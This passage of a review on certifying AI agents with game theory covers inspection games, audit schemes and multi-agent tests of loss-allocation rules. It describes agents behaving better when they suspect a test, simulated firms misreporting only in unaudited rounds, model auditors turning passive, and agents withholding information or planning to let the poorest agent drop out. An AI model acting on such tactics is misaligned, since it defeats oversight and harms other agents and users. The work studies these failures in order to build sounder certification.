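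Messages are less useful when agents can gain by breaking their word. When Madmoun and Lahlou let agents send one-word messages in a public goods game with punishment, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. They explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A certifier who measured only contributions would have judged the messages a success. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4.0, messages brought contributions to 100% and earnings rose slightly. In a group of four, however, a multiplier of 4.0 returns every token to the player who gave it, so contributing no longer reduces that player's earnings and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

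Agents can also withhold information when sharing it carries no penalty and would give every agent the best result. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) analyses 8,807 pieces of private reasoning from agents in this situation. The models that cooperated poorly mostly understood the task but withheld information deliberately, as though they were bargaining.

### Raising the stakes

Scaling up all the payoffs in a dilemma should reduce cooperation that comes from error, but not cooperation that comes from a dislike of inequality. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They report that cooperation depended on the size of the payoffs, so dislike of inequality alone cannot explain it. The direction of the effect needs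 checking, because the paper's text describes Option A as defection while its payoff table makes it the cooperative choice. The language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

Li and Shirado found that o1 cooperated somewhat more in the one-shot public goods game when it had more points to contribute, whereas a selfish but error-prone player would cooperate less. A certifier should test an agent at the contract sizes it will handle, because that simple model would not predict how the agent's behaviour changes between a $200 order and a $20,000 one.

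### Which regularities carry over

Bin Tareaf grades each finding by how far it can be relied on. No finding earned the top grade, which requires it to match the human level, hold when the prompt changes and arise in the same way as in people. The verdicts below use a looser standard: whether a certifier could use the human regularity as a first guess. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the changes between versions are a reason to repeat the tests on any later model.

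| Regularity | People | Models | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in a one-shot dilemma | About 37% | Mostly near 0 or near 100% | No |
| More cooperation with a lasting partner | Yes | Yes for some capable models, no for most small ones | In part |
| Falling contributions to a public good | From 50% to 15% over ten rounds | One of eleven small models declined | No |
| Reciprocity | Many give only if others do | 21 of 25 models reciprocate to some degree | Mostly |
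| Cooperation in a known last round | 10–20% | From 0 to 59% | No |
| Costly punishment | 1.66 punishments per reward, and contributions rise | At most 0.88 per reward, and contributions often fall | No |
| Trust | Senders pass on about half | Index from 0.03 to 0.66 | In part |
| Fair offers | About 40% | 40–50% for Anthropic's models, 20–60% for small ones | In part |
| Rejection of unfair offers | Often, below about 30% | Average thresholds of 7–22%, often unrelated to payoffs | Weakly |

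## What happens when the assessment itself is a game?

In the experiments described so far, the tester chose a game and the model played it. A firm seeking a certificate is also in a contest with the certifier. Researchers have mostly studied this contest as one between inspectors and offenders. Their models differ on whether a harsher penalty makes people behave better, which matters to any certification scheme.

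### The inspection game

Suppose a certificate requires a firm to retest its purchasing agent after every update. Complying is worth 0 to the firm. Skipping the test gains it 4 if nobody notices and costs it 8 if the certifier finds out. The certifier pays 2 for an inspection, which always uncovers a violation, and loses 10 if it misses one. With the firm's payoff first:

| | Certifier inspects | Certifier does not inspect |
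|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm violates | −8, −2 | 4, −10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the certifier always inspects, the firm complies, and the inspections are a waste of money. If the certifier stops, the firm starts skipping tests, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only Nash equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two choices.

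Let c be the probability of an inspection and v the probability of a violation. The firm gains 4(1 − c) − 8c = 4 − 12c on average if it violates and 0 if it complies, so it is indifferent when c = 1/3. The certifier loses 2 if it inspects and 10v on average if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when v = 1/5.

If the penalty rises from 8 to 20, the firm's condition becomes 4 − 24c = 0, so inspection falls to 1/6. The certifier's condition contains none of the firm's payoffs, so the violation rate stays at 1/5. The harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections but not violations, and the share of cases with an undetected violation rises from 13% to 17%.

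In this model, the certifier's own payoffs determine how often the firm violates. If an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, the violation rate would halve to 1/10. It would also halve if a missed violation cost the certifier 20, for example because the certifier had to compensate the firm's customers.

### The same game with errors

Quantal response equilibrium keeps these payoffs but lets both sides make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The logit formula gives two equations that have to hold together:

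v = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4 − 12c)))

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10v − 2)))

For the harsher penalty, 24 replaces 12. The table compares the solutions at λ = 0.5 with the Nash equilibrium.

| | Nash, penalty 8 | Nash, penalty 20 | QRE, penalty 8 | QRE, penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | 20% | 20% | 23% | 9% |
| Certifier inspects | 33% | 17% | 54% | 36% |
| Undetected violations, share of all cases | 13% | 17% | 11% | 6% |
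| Certifier's average cost | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The models differ in how a nearly indifferent firm behaves. In the Nash equilibrium, the firm is exactly indifferent, so it violates at whatever rate keeps the certifier indifferent too, and that rate doesn't depend on the firm's own penalty. In QRE, the firm's violation rate depends directly on how much it stands to gain or lose. A harsher penalty makes a violation a worse mistake, so the firm makes it less often. The certifier responds by inspecting less, but not by enough to bring the violation rate back up to its previous level.

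The certifier's best policy therefore depends on which model it believes. If it believes the Nash equilibrium, it should not expect heavier penalties to reduce violations and should make inspections cheaper instead. Under QRE, heavier penalties cut violations by more than half and lower the certifier's total costs by 40%. Halving the cost of inspections also helps under QRE, cutting violations from 23% to 17%, though it helps less than in the Nash equilibrium.

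### Who keeps the fine, and who moves first

The Nash result depends on the certifier gaining nothing from the penalty. If the certifier kept the fine, a larger fine would make inspecting more attractive, and the violation rate would be 1/9 with a fine of 8 and 1/15 with a fine of 20. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied inspection games in which standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations but bonuses for compliance increase them. In theory, a bonus can have this effect if the inspector has to pay it whenever an inspection finds nothing wrong, because inspections then cost more. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations.

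The result also depends on both sides choosing at the same time. Suppose instead that the certifier announces an inspection rate and sticks to it. If the rate is just above 1/3, a firm that maximises its payoff always complies, and the certifier's average cost is about 0.67 instead of 2. With a penalty of 20, a rate just above 1/6 is enough and the average cost falls to about 0.33, so penalties are useful again even though nobody makes mistakes.

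Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version for an agency that commits to auditing some kinds of claim more often than others, such as benefit applications that state low assets. They assume that applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency, and show that raising the penalty or lowering the cost of an audit still never leaves the agency worse off. They also show that an exactly optimal policy may not exist. The inspection game illustrates why. At a rate of exactly 1/3, the firm is indifferent and may violate, so the certifier has to inspect slightly more often, but any rate above 1/3 could be lowered slightly and still deter the firm.

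However, a rate just above the threshold works badly if the firm makes mistakes. At that rate, a firm with λ = 0.5 is almost indifferent, so it violates almost half the time and the certifier's average cost rises to about 4. Against such a firm, the certifier minimises its average cost, at 1.7, by announcing that it will inspect about three cases in four. The certifier must also resist the temptation to skip inspections once firms are complying, and firms must believe that it will.

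### What people do

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the Nash prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became "inspectees", who could steal from one another, and the other half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with one inspector for each inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to inspect and earned 10 for catching a thief.

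The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. It rose halfway through the first experiment and fell halfway through the second, so that practice or boredom could not explain the result. The table gives the middle half of the rates across rounds. Its last column shows the logit QRE predictions for λ = 0.1, a value chosen by hand as an illustration.

| | Nash | First experiment | Second experiment | QRE, λ = 0.1 |
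|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% | 55% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% | 34% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% | 51% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% | 46% |

The higher fine reduced both theft and inspection, with a stronger effect on theft. QRE predicts this pattern, although it understates the fall in inspection in the first experiment and predicts too little theft in the second. Nash equilibrium correctly predicts that inspection falls but greatly exaggerates by how much, and it misses the fall in theft.

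Rauhut and Junker explained the result with simulated players who learn from past rounds. When these players made no errors, their average rates of theft and inspection matched the Nash equilibrium, though the rates swung widely from round to round. Adding random errors damped the swings and made theft depend on the fine. Players whose decisions were about half random behaved most like the human participants, while players who only misjudged how often others stole or inspected did not match them. Rauhut and Junker compared the simulations with the human data by eye, and they acknowledge that their results depend on their choice of random noise. They conclude that punishment deters people because their rationality is limited.

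If that is right, penalties should have less effect on violations as players become more precise. In the certification example, raising λ from 0.5 to 5 almost removes the effect. The harsher penalty then lowers violations only from 19% to 17%, while halving inspections from 36% to 18%. A firm that uses AI to work out its best response to the certifier might behave more like these precise players than like the Leipzig students.

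*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) changed the other incentive, what inspectors stood to gain from inspecting. The 200 participants were either citizens, who could steal from one another, or inspectors. Nash equilibrium predicts that stronger incentives to inspect will reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but people also inspected more, as QRE predicts. The 2015 article describes an earlier experiment, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009), as confirming that higher punishments reduce inspections but not crime. That description is hard to reconcile with the fall in theft in the 2009 Leipzig data. In both the 2009 and 2015 experiments, people responded to their own incentives, contrary to the Nash prediction.

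Cason and Gangadharan (2006) ran an experiment in which participants moved between two groups, with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying. Here too, compliance changed less sharply than theory predicted, and a simple model of bounded rationality explained the gap. A certifier that rewards a good record with lighter inspection should probably expect a similarly muted response from people.

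All these results assume that offenders have some idea of how often inspectors check. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) examined what people infer when they see only the penalty. The 675 participants played once, in groups of three. One person could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. The fine for a detected taker was 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points, and an enforcer chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. The potential taker saw the fine but not the detection probability. Depending on the group, the fine was set by another participant, by the enforcer, or at random by the computer.

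Enforcers monitored more at higher fines when a person had chosen the fine, but the size of the fine made no difference when the computer had drawn it. Inspectors in Leipzig monitored less at higher fines. Here, though, the rules offered enforcers no reward for catching anyone, so those who paid for extra monitoring were probably acting on principle.

Potential takers did not anticipate any of this. On average, they expected almost the same detection probability at the highest fine as at the lowest, with differences from −5 to +3 percentage points across the three set-ups. Individuals disagreed, with 34% expecting more monitoring at higher fines and 33% expecting less. Higher fines still reduced taking. Where separate people set the fine and monitored, the statistical estimates imply that about 74% of those who expected little monitoring would take the money at the lowest fine, compared with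 about 32% at a fine of 1,300 points. The fine deterred taking directly, not by signalling stricter monitoring. A certifier that wants firms to expect frequent inspections therefore has to tell them so credibly, because they will not infer it from a severe penalty in the contract.

### The firm as the player

In the experiments above, the person who decides whether to break the rule also pays the fine. When the system under assessment is an AI agent, the player could be the firm that seeks the certificate, the training process that shapes the model, or the agent itself. A fine costs the firm money. The equivalent in training is a signal that makes some behaviour less likely. A deployed agent owns nothing, so it pays no fine.

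Models of people carry over most easily to the firm, since people run it. In practice, the firm also faces the certifier more than once. Inspecting one in three updates will not deter a firm that knows in advance which ones the certifier will check.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a game between a firm and an auditor. The firm reports a figure about its system in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports, and the auditor compares some of the reports with the truth. In one test, the auditor chose four rounds at random. When the firm knew which four, it misreported only in the others, and the auditor never detected it in 30 runs. The researchers then kept the draw secret from two firms, and the auditor caught both in every run, after an average of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds. A certifier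 can therefore publish how often it inspects, which it must do to commit to a rate, but it should keep the dates private.

The benchmark also tests an auditor that checks every remaining round once it has seen a suspicious gap. Against a firm that always misreported by the same amount, this halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with audits at fixed intervals. It had no effect on a firm that knew the regular audit dates, because audits on those dates never found a gap. Frequent audits are also not enough when a report covers few cases, because the auditor then has to allow for more chance variation. Burnat and Davidson therefore test a minimum sample size, but such a rule would flag an honest firm that has few users.

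The benchmark tests audit schemes against simulated firms that have no payoffs and follow rules the researchers fixed in advance. It therefore cannot show whether a real firm would gain by behaving this way, or how often real firms do.

Firms also learn from inspections that do not happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that is unsure whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate. A functioning one can work harder to audit more often, but even its best effort sometimes fails to produce an audit. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. Lukyanov proves that, under certain conditions, a long enough period without audits leads every firm that is not committed to compliance to violate, even though a functioning inspector is by then trying as hard as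 it can.

Some invented numbers show how quickly beliefs can shift. Suppose the firm starts with a 10% suspicion that its certifier is constrained. A constrained certifier audits in 10% of periods and a functioning one in 50%, so the firm initially expects an audit with probability 46%. After four silent periods, Bayes' rule raises its suspicion to 54% and lowers the expected audit rate to 28%, below the one-in-three rate that deters a violation in the inspection game. The calculation ignores the future, and a firm that values its certificate would wait longer before violating. Lukyanov notes that the silence that suffices for the proof can become very long when players are patient.

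A clean audit, one that finds nothing, shows that the certifier can still do its job. A public register that listed only violations would omit this. Certifiers of AI agents are new, and firms do not yet know how much these certifiers can inspect, so the certifiers have a reason to publish the number of audits they complete as well as what they find.

### The training process as the player

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) applies the inspection game to two models that learn together. The solver answers questions, and the auditor decides whether to challenge an answer. Neither model has to reason about rewards. In the paper, a model has an "incentive" to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, so the player is the training process that adjusts each model.

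The solver gets a reward r(A) when its answer is good or goes unchallenged, and a lower one, r(M), when the auditor exposes a bad answer. It also gets a bonus Ω (omega) for a bad answer, because standard training can favour replies that merely sound convincing. The auditor earns r(catch) for exposing a bad answer, loses r(fp) for challenging a good one, and pays r(audit) for every challenge. If Ω is positive but smaller than r(A) − r(M), and exposing a bad answer earns more than a challenge costs, the only equilibrium is mixed:

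probability of a good answer = (r(catch) − r(audit)) / (r(catch) + r(fp))

probability of a challenge = Ω / (r(A) − r(M))

The certification example is the special case where Ω = 4, r(A) − r(M) = 12, r(catch) = 10, r(audit) = 2 and r(fp) = 0. The formulas then predict good answers 80% of the time and challenges a third of the time. Again, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces the number of challenges and leaves the quality of the answers unchanged.

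Training will not necessarily settle at this equilibrium. The paper's preferred outcome, good answers with few challenges, is not an equilibrium, because the bonus Ω pulls the solver towards bad answers when challenges are rare. As bad answers become common, challenges start to increase the auditor's reward, and training makes the auditor more active. The solver then improves, most challenges reduce the auditor's reward, and training makes the auditor passive again. The two models can keep cycling like this, much as the error-free players did in the Leipzig simulations.

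Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models adapt, measures the result on fresh tasks and then chooses again, gradually favouring the sets that have worked well. The researchers tried this on programming problems with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the code to fail. The table shows how often the solver submitted incorrect code for problems outside its training set.

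| Training method | Incorrect code, share of all attempts and refusals |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

Changing the rewards cut the error rate by 52% compared with the best alternative, partly because the solver declined to answer some problems. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding test, the solver submitted incorrect code 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the fixed reward for correctness, but it solved fewer problems. It scored lower there than the model did before training on the study's own measure, which weighs correct answers against errors and refusals. Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Programming also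 suits this approach unusually well, because running the code shows whether it works.

The result matters for certification when a firm relies on one model to check another. An auditor that performs well while the solver makes many mistakes may become passive once the solver improves. If the models keep learning after certification, the certifier should check how often the auditor still challenges answers, and should insert known errors to see whether it finds them.

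### Language models as regulators

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) has three copies of one language model play a regulator, a developer and a user of AI. The developer chooses whether to build a safe product, the regulator whether to enforce the rules, and the user whether to trust the product. In the main set-up, a sale adds 4 to the developer's payoff, making the product safe subtracts 0.5, and breaking the rules under an active regulator subtracts 1.5. If the user trusts the product, the developer is therefore indifferent between building a safe product and an unsafe one when the regulator enforces the rules a third of the time. The regulator has a reason to enforce them only if its reward for catching the developer is large enough to offset the payoff it loses by enforcing them.

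GPT-4o and Mistral Large played the users, developers and regulators in these games very differently. When users could see the regulator's reputation and base their trust on it, GPT-4o's users became more trusting in single games, and its developers and regulators mostly cooperated. Under the same conditions, Mistral Large's users withheld trust, its developers built unsafe products and its regulators did not enforce the rules. In games of ten rounds, cooperation among GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined, while Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

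Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combine the payoffs with what they learned about real regulators from their training text. The disagreement makes it hard to use either model to forecast how human regulators and firms will behave. The experiment is more informative about the agents that took part. A certifier that delegates inspections to an AI agent would need to test that agent too, since the choice of model could determine whether the agent enforces the rules at all.

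### When an agent recognises a test

The agent under assessment can also be the player. It cannot pay a fine, but training may have taught it to behave differently in situations that look like tests, which makes evaluation awareness a problem for the certifier.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, and a model that would have behaved well anyway can also notice a test. But a low rate of violations in tests is not enough to show how the model would behave in ordinary use.

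The inspection game shows how large the difference could be. An agent that chooses like the error-prone firm, with λ = 0.5 and the original payoffs, breaks the rules 2% of the time if it is certain that someone is watching and 80% of the time if it thinks the chance is one in ten. Its motives and precision are the same in both cases. The payoffs are a loose analogy, since nobody knows what a model's equivalent would be. Still, a certifier who saw only the 2% could easily conclude that the agent has no inclination to break rules.

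More generally, suppose an agent breaks a rule at rate t when it suspects a test and at rate d when it does not. It suspects a test in a share s of test runs and a share r of real uses. Its violation rate is then

in tests: st + (1 − s)d

in real use: rt + (1 − r)d

and the second exceeds the first by (s − r)(d − t).

With invented values of t = 1%, d = 10%, s = 95% and r = 5%, the certifier measures a violation rate of about 1.5%, while the rate in real use is about 9.6%. Running the test 10,000 times would reduce the standard error to about 0.1 percentage points, but the result would still estimate the violation rate during testing rather than in real use. The same problem applies to cooperation rates, λ and any other number a tester derives from an agent's play.

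The gap disappears if the agent behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (d = t), or if tests look exactly like real use (s = r). A certifier therefore needs evidence for at least one of these conditions. Building tests from records of real use may bring s closer to r. A high rate of suspicion in tests does not by itself prove there is a gap, because the agent might be just as suspicious in real use.

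A tester can estimate d − t with the check that Reid and colleagues list, which is to tell the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that it is live. This works only if the agent believes what the tester tells it. Suppose the agent always suspects a test when told it is being tested, and still suspects one 80% of the time when told it is live. With the same values of t and d, its violation rate would differ by only 1.8 percentage points between the two conditions, although the true difference between d and t is 9 points. A certifier might dismiss a 1.8-point difference as noise.

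The certifier could correct for this by dividing the difference in violations by the difference in suspicion. Here, dividing 1.8 points by 0.2 recovers the 9 points. The correction assumes that the instructions affect the agent's conduct only through its suspicion, and it requires a reliable measure of that suspicion. The agent's written output is an imperfect measure, because an agent may not mention that it suspects a test, or may mention the possibility without acting on it.

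## Can a deployment's rules be certified by playing the agents against one another?

Each of the three purchasing agents that chased the cheaper server supplier behaved acceptably. A certifier who wanted to prevent the price spiral might therefore do better to change the setting rather than the agents, for instance by limiting how often an agent may switch suppliers. Such a limit is a deployment rule, meaning a rule of the setting in which agents work. A certifier can test a deployment rule by keeping the agents the same, changing only the rule and comparing the outcomes.

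Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, turns this idea into a certification procedure. Red-teaming usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and Chen applies it to rules. The procedure could test rules on communication, delegation, voting, budgets and audits, but Chen tests only rules about who bears the loss when a group of agents fails at a joint task. The loss might be a smaller budget, throttling or a shutdown, and the person who configures the deployment can often set this rule in one sentence.

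### One shortfall, five rules

In Chen's game, three agents hold 12 units between them and have three rounds to contribute a threshold amount to a common fund. If they reach the threshold, the game ends and everyone still playing survives. If they are short after the first or second round, a rule determines which agent drops out, and its remaining units leave the game too. If they are short after the third round, everyone drops out. The standard prompt tells each agent to survive and become the richest.

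Chen compares five rules. Under "all or nothing", nobody drops out before the end. Under the other four, one agent drops out after each failed round: a random one, the one with the most votes, the poorest or the richest.

Suppose agents A, B and C hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. All three can survive, because together they have 12. The table shows what happens if nobody contributes in the first round.

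| Rule | Who drops out | Units left | Can the survivors still pay 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nobody | 12 | Yes |
| Random | A, B or C, with equal chances | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A dropped out |
| Vote | Whoever gets the most votes | 11, 7 or 6 | Only if A dropped out |
| Poorest | A | 11 | Yes |
| Richest | C | 6 | No |

Under the poorest rule, B and C can let A drop out and then pay 10 of their 11 units. A cannot prevent this, because it is still the poorest after paying its only unit. Chen describes this as stable play. B and C would need to pay only 9 units between them if A paid its unit, but paying early is risky. If B pays all 5 of its units while C holds back, B becomes the poorest and drops out instead of A.

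Under the richest rule, an early failure is usually fatal for the whole group, so everyone has a reason to pay immediately. However, C can protect itself for one round by paying just 2 units, which makes B the richest. B then drops out, and the group can raise at most 7 of the 10 units it needs.

### What happened when only the rule changed

There are 19 ways to divide 12 units among three agents, and Chen combined each with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven populations, each made up of copies of one model, played every context under every rule four to six times, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents that dropped out.

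| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

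Within each row, the agents and tasks stay the same and only the rule changes. The gap between the best and worst rule ranges from 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The richest rule is the safest for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four other models.

Chen concludes that there is no safe default. All or nothing still seems a reasonable first guess, because it is the safest rule for six of the seven models and its average loss across all seven is 9%, compared with 19% for the random rule and at least 32% for the others. But the two most capable models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, lost 41% and 23% of their agents under it, and the five that lost almost no agents are small or older. Two models are too few to show a trend, but a certifier should not assume that the rule is safe for a stronger agent.

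The agents' written reasoning suggests why they failed. Under the random rule, GPT-5.1 often reasoned that "contributing now does not reduce my personal risk of dying" and held on to its units. Under the voting rule, it contributed only 5% of the threshold in the first round of failed games and kept the rest of its units to bargain with. Under the richest rule, GPT-4.1 mini often tried to avoid being the richest, so the group fell just short of the threshold.

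The poorest rule was not clearly the safest in any context for any model. A poorest agent dropped out in 30% to 87% of games under it, depending on the model. That figure alone does not show that the others meant to sacrifice the poorest agent, because that agent drops out after any failed round, whatever the cause. The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of intent. In one game where the agents held 0, 2 and 10 units and the threshold was 12, an agent made an exploitative plan to contribute nothing at first so that the poorest would drop out. The plan was also mistaken, because it had the agent contributing 12 units in the third round when nobody held more than 10.

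### Naming who will lose

Chen looked for the cause in GPT-5.1, which lost more agents under the poorest rule than any other model. In one version of the prompt, Chen left out the sentence that named who would drop out but kept the rule in force. In single-round games, the poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time with the sentence and 22% without it. Removing the sentence also raised average payments from 29% of the threshold to 129%. Without it, the prompts for the poorest and richest rules were identical, and the difference in losses between the two rules disappeared.

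Chen attributes the effect to "identity salience", meaning that the rule draws attention to a particular agent, and rules out the payoffs as the cause because they did not change. But the agents also learn what their payoffs are from the sentence. If B and C read that the poorest will drop out, they know they are safe. Without the sentence, each has to worry about dropping out itself. A selfish player might therefore pay more without the sentence, even if labels did not especially draw its attention.

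Another of Chen's tests fits this simpler explanation. Presenting the same information in neutral wording barely changed how often the poorest dropped out in three-round games (84% compared with 87%). The experiments show that disclosing the target matters, but they don't show whether naming it has a further effect. A tester could find out by expressing the same information in a formula, or by drawing attention to an agent that is no more likely than the others to lose.

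Anonymity gave less protection when play was repeated. Over three rounds, the poorest agent dropped out in 87% of games with the sentence and 65% without it. Once one agent had dropped out, the others could work out the rule, and at least one did in 43 of 44 games. Anonymity also made the richest rule more dangerous, raising losses by 29 points, because the richest agent no longer knew it had to pay to save itself. Replacing the competitive goal with a cooperative one helped only partly, and the poorest agent still dropped out in 68% of games.

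### Focal points and the choice of equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to all players for reasons other than its payoff. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. They often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any matching number wins the same prize. Chen's game can also have several equilibria, including some in which everyone survives and some in which the group sacrifices its poorest member. Naming the poorest agent in the rule may make the sacrifice equilibria more prominent.

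A certifier cannot assume that AI agents and people notice the same things. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models coordination questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had already answered. When asked to coordinate, the models in the main comparison kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification before picking the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. If agents choose a target this way, the order in which a prompt lists the possible targets could decide who bears the loss, so a tester should vary that order.

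Payoffs also affect which equilibrium players reach. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which two agents each choose Query or Local. Each earns 0.55 if both choose Query and 0.35 if both choose Local. If they differ, the one that chose Query gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If an agent thinks its partner will choose Query with probability p, its expected payoffs are

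Query: 0.55p − 0.10(1 − p)

Local: 0.50p + 0.35(1 − p).

Query is better only if p is above 0.9. Game theorists call the Query equilibrium payoff-dominant, because it gives both players higher payoffs, and the Local equilibrium risk-dominant, because Local is the better choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

Quantal response equilibrium is one way to predict which of the two will occur. The modeller starts with a precision (λ) of zero, where both players choose at random, and follows the equilibrium as λ rises. At the start, Local earns 0.425 on average and Query 0.225, so the path leads to Local. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to select equilibria and finds that it leads to risk-dominant ones. But as *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) points out, such theories are not evidence that language-model agents form their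 beliefs this way.

### A reference player that sets a norm

Chen also compares each population with a simulated reference player. This player picks an equilibrium with the most survivors among those possible under a rule. If several tie, it avoids sacrificing an agent singled out by its wealth. At each decision, it has a 10% chance of paying a random amount instead.

This player is a norm because it describes how well a group could do under the rule, without predicting that any group will. In the Query game, the same standard would select Query, while quantal response equilibrium predicts Local. A population that always chose Local would therefore match the forecast but fall short of the norm.

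Chen subtracts the reference player's losses from the population's and calls the result the Institutional Alignment Gap. A positive gap means the agents did worse than the reference player under the same rule. The table shows the figures for GPT-4.1 mini, with small differences due to rounding.

| Rule | Agents lost | Lost by the reference player | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0% | 47% | −47 |
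| Random | 13% | 79% | −65 |
| Vote | 13% | 25% | −12 |
| Poorest | 16% | 4% | +12 |
| Richest | 29% | 26% | +3 |

GPT-4.1 mini lost the most agents under the richest rule, but its gap to the reference player is largest under the poorest rule, where the reference player loses hardly any agents. The choice of measure can also change which rule looks safest. Gemini 3 Pro lost the fewest agents under the richest rule, but its gap is smallest under the random rule. A certifier should therefore set limits on the losses themselves and use the gap to check whether the agents could have played better.

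The large negative gaps arise mostly because the reference player copes badly with its own random payments. Chen reports that every gap keeps its sign when the rate of these errors varies from 0 to 20%, but also attributes the reference player's losses to them. These statements cannot both be true of the all-or-nothing rule. Without errors, the reference player would lose nobody, so a model that also lost nobody would have a gap of zero rather than a negative one.

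### From test results to a certificate

The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose covers one version of one agent. Chen's covers a deployment rule for a particular context and population, so the certifier has to test the group:

1. Measure the context: how unequal the agents' resources are, and how demanding the task is for the group and for its richest member.
2. Fix the population by recording the exact version of every model.
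3. Describe the candidate rule: how far it concentrates losses, whether it names who bears them, and whether they fall on poorer or richer agents.
4. Run the agents under the rule in the deployment's own trial environment, and run the reference player for comparison.
5. Reject the rule if the group collapses or exploits a member more often than limits set in advance, or if too few agents survive.
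6. List the remaining risks and anything that would defeat the argument for safety.
7. Monitor the deployment, and certify again after a relevant change.

The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Chen lists possible defeaters of this argument, including hidden communication, collusion, larger coalitions, hostile prompts and differences between the trial and the real deployment.

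Chen leaves the numerical limits to the certifier, and these limits determine how many games the test needs. If a group plays six games without a collapse, its true collapse rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 games without a collapse, assuming the games are independent. Chen's four to six games per context and rule can therefore help a certifier choose which contexts and rules to test further, but they are too few to certify even one context.

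The procedure requires renewed certification if the model, the prompt, the rule or the software that coordinates the agents changes. If resources change, the context must also be measured again. During monitoring, repeated losses by the same kind of agent should trigger an alert. A certificate that relies on anonymity should probably lapse as soon as the agents can see who drops out, since they may then infer the rule.

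A certifier cannot assume that a small change to a group of agents is harmless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran a similar threshold game in which six players each hold 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they pay less than 120 units in total, they may all lose their savings. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every game. When the researchers replaced one of the six with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3 typically paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group with 118.

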